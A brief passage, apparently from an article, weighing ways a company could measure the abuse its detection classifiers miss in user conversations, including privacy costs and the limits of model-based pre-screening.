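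Measuring what the software misses has a more serious drawback, because reviewers would have to read unflagged conversations, nearly all from people who had done nothing wrong. A company could ask users for permission, but fraudsters would presumably refuse. It could instead have a model read the conversations and show reviewers only the doubtful ones, although that model might miss the same things as the classifiers it was checking.
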